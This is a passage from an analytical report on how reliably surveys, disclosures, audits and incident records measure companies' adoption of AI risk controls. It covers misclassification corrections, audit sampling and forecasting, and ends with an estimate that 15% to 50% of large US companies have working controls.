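The weight a figure deserves depends mainly on which stage of adoption the evidence can show and how easily a company without the practice could have produced the same evidence.

| Evidence | Stage it can observe | Coverage | Likely error | Cost of a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in survey | Written policy and assigned responsibility; controls only as the respondent imagines them | People who choose to answer, mostly at large companies that use AI | Too high for policies and controls | None |
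| Official or compulsory survey | The same, if officials ask; most ask only about AI use | A random sample of companies, or the larger firms a regulator supervises | Either way if few reply; too high if a regulator asks about its own rules | Little if voluntary, penalties if compulsory |
| Disclosure | Written policy and board oversight | Listed companies, few private ones | Too low, because companies omit what they needn't publish | Fines and lawsuits over securities filings, less over a web page |
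| Audit | Working controls, if the auditor tests them | Few companies, seldom a random selection | Controls look too rare if inspectors pick risky firms, too common if companies pay their own auditors | A fine or a lost certificate |
| Incident record | Failed controls; reduced harm only if somebody counts the systems in use | Failures that somebody noticed and reported | Too few failures, and careful companies can look worst | Fines where reporting is compulsory |

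The best kind of evidence depends on the purpose. An anonymous survey is more likely than an annual report to reveal that staff skipped a test, but an annual report is better evidence that a board committee exists.

Two sources that err in opposite directions can also set lower and upper limits on the true figure. Companies seldom publish an AI policy they don't have, so a count of published policies gives a minimum, while a survey gives a rough maximum because executives seldom deny having a policy that exists. By this reasoning, the share of large American companies with a written policy lies somewhere between the 38% that publish one and the 98% in EY's survey, although the two figures don't cover the same companies. The range is so wide that any estimate within it depends mostly on how far the forecaster trusts the survey.

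### Correcting a reported percentage

Epidemiologists have a formula for this problem because medical tests also give wrong answers. A survey question's sensitivity is the share of companies with a practice that say they have it, and its specificity is the share of companies without the practice that say they don't. The companies that answer "yes" therefore include most of those with the practice and some of those without it.

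reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose 75% of companies in a survey report working AI controls, and 95% of the companies with such controls say so. If half of the companies without them correctly answer "no", the true rate is (0.75 + 0.5 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.5 − 1), or about 56%. If only 30% correctly answer "no", the true rate is 0.05/0.25, or 20%.

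| Specificity | True share with working controls | Share of "yes" answers that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 76% | 97% |
| 0.7 | 69% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 25% |

All these inputs are illustrative. The same 75% "yes" rate could mean that three-quarters of companies control their AI or that a fifth do, depending on the specificity, which no survey of AI governance has measured. The last column matters to anyone who judges a single company by its answer. An insurer that charged less to every applicant answering "yes" would be right about 97% of them in the first row and 25% in the last.

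Sensitivity also matters. The lender in the earlier example tested its loan model under older banking rules, so it might have said it had no AI controls. If such cases lowered sensitivity to 0.85, the 56% figure would rise to 71%.

The formula also rules out some assumptions. A specificity of 0.2 means that 80% of the companies without controls claim to have them. With a reported rate of 75%, the true rate would then be negative, which is impossible. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, advise analysts to leave such combinations out of their ranges.

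One example shows how much the correction depends on knowing the test's error rates well. In a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of the 225 who took a rapid HIV test were positive, or 5.3%. The correction reduced this to 2.4%, but the standard error was 3.7 points, larger than the estimate itself. Most of that uncertainty came from the test's specificity, the share of people without HIV who test negative. Another study had estimated it from just 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

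Where nobody has measured the error rate, an analyst can use a range. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a paper on detecting faults in industrial machines, does this for human reviewers who sometimes hear a fault in a healthy machine. It assumes a false-positive rate of 5% to 10% for easy recordings and 15% to 30% for a group with many hard ones. Error rates probably also vary between survey questions. A company without a certificate is unlikely to believe it has one, but it can easily believe that its testing is "robust", so the two questions need different corrections.

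The formula corrects for wrong answers but not for an unrepresentative sample. If well-governed companies are more likely to reply, the error that Meng's identity describes remains after the correction, so an analyst would have to adjust for both problems.

### Checking a few dozen respondents

A sponsor could measure the missing number by inspecting a random subset of its respondents. Suppose 500 companies answer a survey and 375 (75%) report working controls. The sponsor draws 60 at random, of which 45 had said "yes" and 15 "no". Auditors who don't know how each company answered visit all 60 and apply one written definition of a working control. They find working controls at 32 of the 45 companies that reported them and at one of the 15 that didn't.

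- Sensitivity: 32 of the 33 companies with working controls had said "yes", or 0.97
- Specificity: 14 of the 27 companies without them had said "no", or 0.52
- True rate: (0.75 + 0.52 − 1) / (0.97 + 0.52 − 1), or about 55%

The margin of error is about 11 points, so the result would rule out both the reported 75% and the 20% in the earlier example. The auditors also have to visit some companies that answered "no" to find out how many had controls under another name.

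The result is less useful for other surveys. The specificity estimate rests on 27 companies, and its margin of error runs from roughly 0.33 to 0.71. If a different survey also reported 75%, the true rate could be anywhere from 27% to 68%, even if its respondents made the same mistakes. Edwards and colleagues warn that error rates from one study may not carry over to another. A consultancy would therefore help its clients most by checking its own respondents' answers in each survey.

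Refusals would weaken the check. If 12 of the 45 companies that said "yes" refused a visit and auditors confirmed 24 of the other 33, the true rate could be anywhere from 42% to 62%, depending on how many of the 12 would have been confirmed. The sponsor could reduce refusals by asking for consent in the questionnaire and promising that the auditors would not share any company's result.

For years, the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, collected injury figures that employers had recorded themselves, then audited the records behind some of them. For 2006, OSHA (2009) drew 399 workplaces from a list of 117,306 and completed 241 usable audits. It estimated that more than 96% of workplaces kept accurate records, meaning they had correctly recorded at least 95% of the relevant cases.

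GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, pointed out a weakness in this method. Inspectors didn't always have to interview workers, the only source of information that didn't come from the employer. The audits also took place about two years after the injuries, when many of the workers had left. So an employer could pass even if it had left injuries off its records. Auditors checking AI controls would need to speak to the systems' users soon after the survey.

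Conversation alone can also check survey answers when no records exist. Blattman, Jamison and colleagues (2016) ran a field experiment that relied on self-reported crime and drug abuse. Afterwards, local researchers spent several days with a random subset of the participants, won their trust and asked again about four sensitive behaviours and two kinds of spending. Similarly, an interviewer who spent a day with a bank's underwriters could learn about overrides that nobody logged.

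When self-assessments are rarely checked, scores can rise while confidence in their accuracy falls, as has happened in the US defence industry. The Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) explains that the Department of Defense relied on contractors' own statements that they met its security requirements and verified only some of those statements. Independent assessments were due to start in November 2026, but the government suspended them in July. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026) describes a survey of 302 contractors in May. It found that the average self-assessed score had risen in a year from 33 to 51, out of a possible 110, while the share of contractors who were very or extremely confident that their own score was accurate had fallen from 89% to 65%.

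The sponsor, CyberSheath, sells compliance services to these contractors, so it benefits when they doubt their compliance. But the contractors expected an outside check when they answered, which may have made them examine their own scores more carefully. Respondents to AI governance surveys face no such pressure.

### Whether to discard, discount or compare survey figures

One of three positions on opt-in surveys is to discard them. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and payment software and publishes an index of how many of its customers pay for AI, argues in its *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* that surveys are "often unreliable, unsourced, and disconnected from actual business behavior". Evidence from vaccination and election surveys supports discarding them in principle, since a large opt-in sample can be less accurate than a random sample of a few dozen people.

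It is right to discard an opt-in survey when a decision depends on a level, such as the share of US companies using AI, and a better source exists. For that share, Allen recommends the Census Bureau's survey. But transaction data don't show whether a bank tested its loan model, and Ramp's data cover only its own customers, who may differ from other companies as much as survey panels do. No survey asks a random sample of companies across the economy about their controls. A legislator who discarded every opt-in survey on AI risk management would be left with disclosures, evidence from a few supervised industries, and intuition.

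Others would keep the figures but discount them by a rule, such as the formula above with assumed error rates or, more crudely, halving every figure. Discounting works when somebody has measured the errors on a similar question with similar respondents. Without that, a crude rule can make the figures less accurate. Halving would cut EY's 98% for written policies to 49%, although large companies with legal departments probably do have policies. It would also cut AuditBoard's 25% to 12.5%, although its respondents were specialists who had already admitted to an unfinished programme.

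An assumed discount is still a good way to test a decision. If a plan makes sense at both 20% and 56%, the decision doesn't depend on which figure is right.

A more cautious approach is to ignore the levels and use surveys only for direction and for comparing answers within one questionnaire. If the same people overstate everything by a similar amount, the ranking of their answers can still be right. For example, if 60% of companies test their AI and 30% audit it, and both questions have a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.5, the survey would report 77% and 63.5%. The order is correct, but the gap shrinks from 30 points to 13.5. Such comparisons tend to understate real differences, which makes the large gaps in Fifth Quadrant's Australian survey more credible.

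The ranking of practices can be wrong when one question is vaguer than another. If 50% of companies have a precisely defined practice and the specificity is 0.9, the survey reports 52.5%. If 30% have a vaguely defined practice and the specificity is 0.4, it reports 70.5%, so the rarer practice looks more common. Optimistic answers alone can create an apparent gap between "leaders" and other companies, and few repeated surveys in this field are consistent enough to show whether adoption is rising or falling.

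The comparative approach suits a company or regulator deciding what to work on first, but a legislator can't use it to estimate how many companies a law would affect.

### Evidence for three policy decisions

When deciding whether a mandate is needed, policymakers should give the most weight to inspections and to compulsory questionnaires that ask about specific practices, because the decision depends on companies' controls, not their policies. Legislators should first decide how few covered companies would need to have working controls for a mandate to be worthwhile. If the threshold is anything below 70%, estimates of 56% and 20% both support a mandate, and better measurement is unnecessary. If it is 40%, the two estimates lead to opposite decisions, and the legislature should pay to have a sample of companies checked before voting.

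A low adoption rate alone doesn't justify a mandate, which also requires evidence of harm to outsiders. A retailer that never tests its stock forecasts mostly hurts itself, whereas a lender that never tests its credit model hurts people who can't see the fault. Incident records are useful for examples of harm to outsiders, but not for estimating how often it happens.

An impact assessment estimates a law's costs and benefits relative to what companies would do without it. This baseline has to cover every company subject to the law, so an official survey of a random sample should get the most weight, with a separate question for each stage of adoption. If a law covers 10,000 companies and controls cost $50,000 for each company without them, a 10-percentage-point error in the share that already have controls changes the estimated cost by $50 million.

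- If 75% already have controls, the law costs $125 million.
- If 56% have them, it costs $220 million.
- If 20% have them, it costs $400 million.

The benefits change in the same direction as the costs, because the law improves more companies. An official who takes the survey's 75% at face value will understate both. Until a good survey exists, the assessment should include results for a low and a high baseline. It should also allow for controls spreading without the law, and for companies that already do part of the work and would pay less than the full price.

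To judge whether a law worked, officials should rely first on repeated inspections of random samples, starting before the law takes effect, and a comparison group that the law doesn't cover. Saeri and colleagues cite a study that used this kind of comparison to measure how a climate disclosure law affected emissions, not just reporting. After Britain required listed companies to report their emissions in annual reports, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe.

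Survey answers are a poor test of a new law because the law changes how people answer. Once a control is compulsory, saying "no" means admitting an offence. Suppose 40% of companies have the control both before and after the law, and the sensitivity stays at 0.95, but the specificity drops from 0.7 to 0.5 as companies without the control become more reluctant to say so. The reported rate would rise from 56% to 68% with no change in what companies do. Disclosures would also rise, because the law would compel companies to write something, and recorded incidents might rise because better monitoring finds more failures.

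### Questions and powers a law could include

The cheapest way to add to the evidence is to include a question in an existing official survey asking when someone last tested the AI system the business relies on most for decisions about people.

A law could also let the regulator inspect a random sample of covered companies, as well as those that attract complaints, and require the regulator to publish the totals. New York City's hiring law left this out, so outsiders can't tell how many employers should have posted an audit.

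Inspectors also need access to the systems. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should have at least black-box access, meaning they can send a system chosen inputs and see the outputs without examining its workings. An inspector could send a bank's loan model pairs of invented applications that differ in one detail and compare the estimates. The bank wouldn't have to reveal its code, and the same test would work after it replaced the model. But Cen and Alur acknowledge that black-box access can't show whether a developer follows good practice, so an inspector who wanted to know whether anyone at the bank reads the override log would still need documents and interviews.

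They also propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, which forces a legislature to decide who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the law lets banks leave up to 2% of overrides out of the log, and an inspector finds three missing from a random sample of 50. A bank that left out exactly 2% would have three or more missing in about 8% of such samples. If the law presumes compliance and requires a result that a compliant bank would produce less than 5% of the time, the inspector would need to find at least four missing overrides to prove a breach.

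Suppose instead that the bank must prove it omits fewer than 10% of overrides. It would also fail, because a bank that omitted exactly 10% would have three or fewer missing from a sample this size about a quarter of the time. With the same three missing overrides, the bank passes under one rule and fails under the other. A larger sample would narrow the gap between the two rules, so the law should set the sample size along with the presumption.

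Penalties and auditor independence matter as much as access. According to Cen and Alur, the EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms, bars a platform from using the same auditor for more than ten years in a row, and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. New York's fines start at a few hundred dollars per violation. A regulator could also copy a practice from US defence contracting, where each security score is labelled as either the contractor's own assessment or the government's.

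### Forecasting a published figure

A forecaster asked about the adoption of AI risk management has to find out whether the question is about what a particular survey will report or what companies will do, since the answers can be very different. EY's next survey of large US companies will probably report that 95% to 99% have a formal AI governance policy, because the last one reported 98% and the same kind of people will answer. That forecast could be accurate and still be almost no help in estimating how many of those companies test their models.

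The best starting point for forecasting a survey's next published figure is its last result. Gaps between sources persist because each source's sample and definitions stay the same. In March 2026, Ramp estimated that 50.4% of US businesses were paying for AI, while its report showed the government's estimate of AI use as 18.9%. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a paper on surveys of business executives, notes that recent estimates of AI adoption differ by more than a factor of ten. An average of such sources is unlikely to match the figure any of them publishes.

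Companies' stated plans can improve a forecaster's initial estimate of simple facts, such as whether companies use AI. Grundy and Breaux report that 17% to 20% of businesses in the Census survey used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, while 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months. By August, 22% were using it, according to Saeri and colleagues. Allen finds that plans also predicted use well in the first half of 2025. Before that, plans were a less consistent guide, and TechInformed describes adoption falling short of expectations in one period and exceeding them in the next.

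Plans are a worse guide to consequences. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents at companies using AI expected it to shrink their workforce within a year. A year later, Tinkoff and colleagues found that 14% reported a reduction. In the 2026 survey, 39% expected a reduction. If expectations exceed outcomes by the same proportion, about 17% will report one in the 2027 survey. Plans for AI governance also deserve a heavy discount, because the 2025 results showed little sign that Australian organisations had carried out their 2024 plans for clear roles and oversight.

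### Breaks in series and resolution wording

A change of method can move a figure more than a year of real growth, as the Census Bureau's new question did. This also happens outside surveys. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* put the share of businesses paying OpenAI in April 2026 at 32.3%. A month later, Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) announced a new method and put the share at 39.5%, down 0.1 points from the previous month. The revised April figure must therefore have been 39.6%, about seven points above the one first published.

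McKinsey has changed its definition of AI use three times in the nine years since 2017, or about once every three years. At that rate, a definition has about a 30% chance of lasting three years unchanged ((2/3)³ ≈ 0.30). Three changes are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but a forecast for 2029 should allow for a new definition that makes the reported figure jump up or down.

Forecasting questions vary in how carefully they handle this. Good Judgment Open's *What will be the overall artificial intelligence (AI) model adoption rate* asked about April 2026 and specified Ramp's index, the series on the chart and the rounding rule. It also specified that the data "as first reported" would decide the outcome, so Ramp's revision could not change it. The question gave the April 2025 figure, 40.1%, as a starting point. At one stage, forecasters gave a 31% chance that the rate would be 45%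 to 50% and a 25% chance that it would be 50% to 55%. Ramp first reported 50.6%, just inside the second range.

Other questions are worded in ways that invite disputes. The title of Manifold's *Will >50% of Fortune 500 global managers report regularly using generative AI* concerns managers at the largest US companies, but its description relies on McKinsey's global survey, most of whose respondents work elsewhere. Manifold's *Notable bottlenecks to AI adoption by end of 2025* counted any obstacle identified in a survey or report from "a reputable organization". With so many surveys published, almost every plausible obstacle would qualify, yet traders at one point gave compliance and security a 31% chance. Under such wording, a forecaster should estimate the chance that any reputable organization will mention an obstacle, which is much higher than the chance that most companies face it.

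The forecasting site Metaculus has a group of questions about what businesses will report in 2029. Ten forecasters expected 63.5% of businesses to use AI in five or more functions, and six expected 44.3% to cite regulatory uncertainty as a risk. Estimates from so few people can swing widely. The estimated share of business leaders who will call their AI deployment "mature" was 75.4% with three forecasters (Metaculus, *What percentage of business leaders will describe their deployment of AI as*, 2025) and 39.8% with ten.

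Some of these estimates are also far from any published baseline. Seven forecasters put the share of companies that will credit generative AI with at least 11% of their operating profit at 54.4%. In McKinsey's latest survey, only about 6% credited AI of any kind with at least 5% of operating profit and called its value significant, and that share hadn't changed in a year. Adoption could accelerate, but a forecast of 54.4% should include a reason to expect such a large rise. Metaculus annulled a companion question about revenue, *What percentage of companies will report that at least 11% of their* (2025), so forecasts on it will never be scored.

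A sound forecasting question about governance specifies the sponsor, the population, the exact survey item and the first publication. It also specifies what happens if the sponsor drops the item. A question about what companies do has to be resolved with other evidence, such as totals from a regulator's inspections or the number of valid ISO certificates. These questions are harder to write because such records are scarce.

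### A judgement for large US companies

The following range is a judgement-based estimate of the share of US public companies worth more than $1 billion that have working AI controls. A company has working controls if an inspector would find it testing and monitoring most of its important AI systems and acting on bad results. Each step multiplies the previous range by a new share.

| Step | Share used | Basis | Running range |
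|---|---|---|---|
| Has a written AI policy | 80–95% | EY's 98%, reduced because respondents may count drafts | 80–95% |
| Of those, would report specific controls | 68–82% | Health insurers: 63–75% reported specific practices, against 92% with principles | 54–78% |
| Of those, would pass an inspection of one system | 40–75% | Judgement; nobody has measured it | 22–58% |
| Of those, apply the controls to most important systems | 60–90% | Judgement, from gaps between departments and the number of systems per firm | 13–53% |

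Rounded, the range is 15% to 50%, with a central estimate of about 30%.

The first step is the most reliable, since a policy is easy to write and large companies have lawyers to do it. But EY's figure and the insurers' answers are both self-reported. The second step relies on one closely supervised industry, and companies without an AI regulator may well have fewer controls. It also counts single practices, so it can include a company that tests for bias but never audits its models.

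Most of the uncertainty comes from the third step. Its middle value corresponds to a specificity slightly above 0.5 in the Rogan-Gladen formula. In the Australian survey, 34% reported regular testing and 54% rated their testing highly, a ratio of about 63%, but both figures are self-reports, not inspection results. The share could be much higher if executives at big companies are careful, or lower if they resemble the hospital staff who overestimated their handwashing eightfold. The last step may partly repeat the third, because a strict inspector could already have failed a company for controls that covered only one system out of 20. That would make the range too low.

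Multiplying the four low values together and the four high values together gives too wide a range if the errors are independent. But the errors may be correlated, since optimistic executives would distort several steps in the same direction, so the range shouldn't be narrower.

Two other surveys fall near the middle of the range. McKinsey found that about 30% of organisations were at level three or higher in strategy, governance and controls for AI agents, and AuditBoard found that 25% had fully implemented programmes. Both support the range only weakly because they rely on self-reports from other kinds of company. The survey by EY and Oxford Economics found that 6% had full controls on most or all of their AI agents. That figure is below the range because the survey applied a strict test to a newer technology. If agents come to make up most of a company's important AI systems before controls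 on them catch up, the range should move towards 6%.

The range is narrow enough for a legislator who would support a mandate at any adoption rate under 70%, but it doesn't settle the question for one whose threshold is 30%, and more opt-in surveys wouldn't improve it. Inspecting 60 companies drawn at random from the full list would give a margin of error of about 12 points, which is narrower than the range above, and would replace all four steps.
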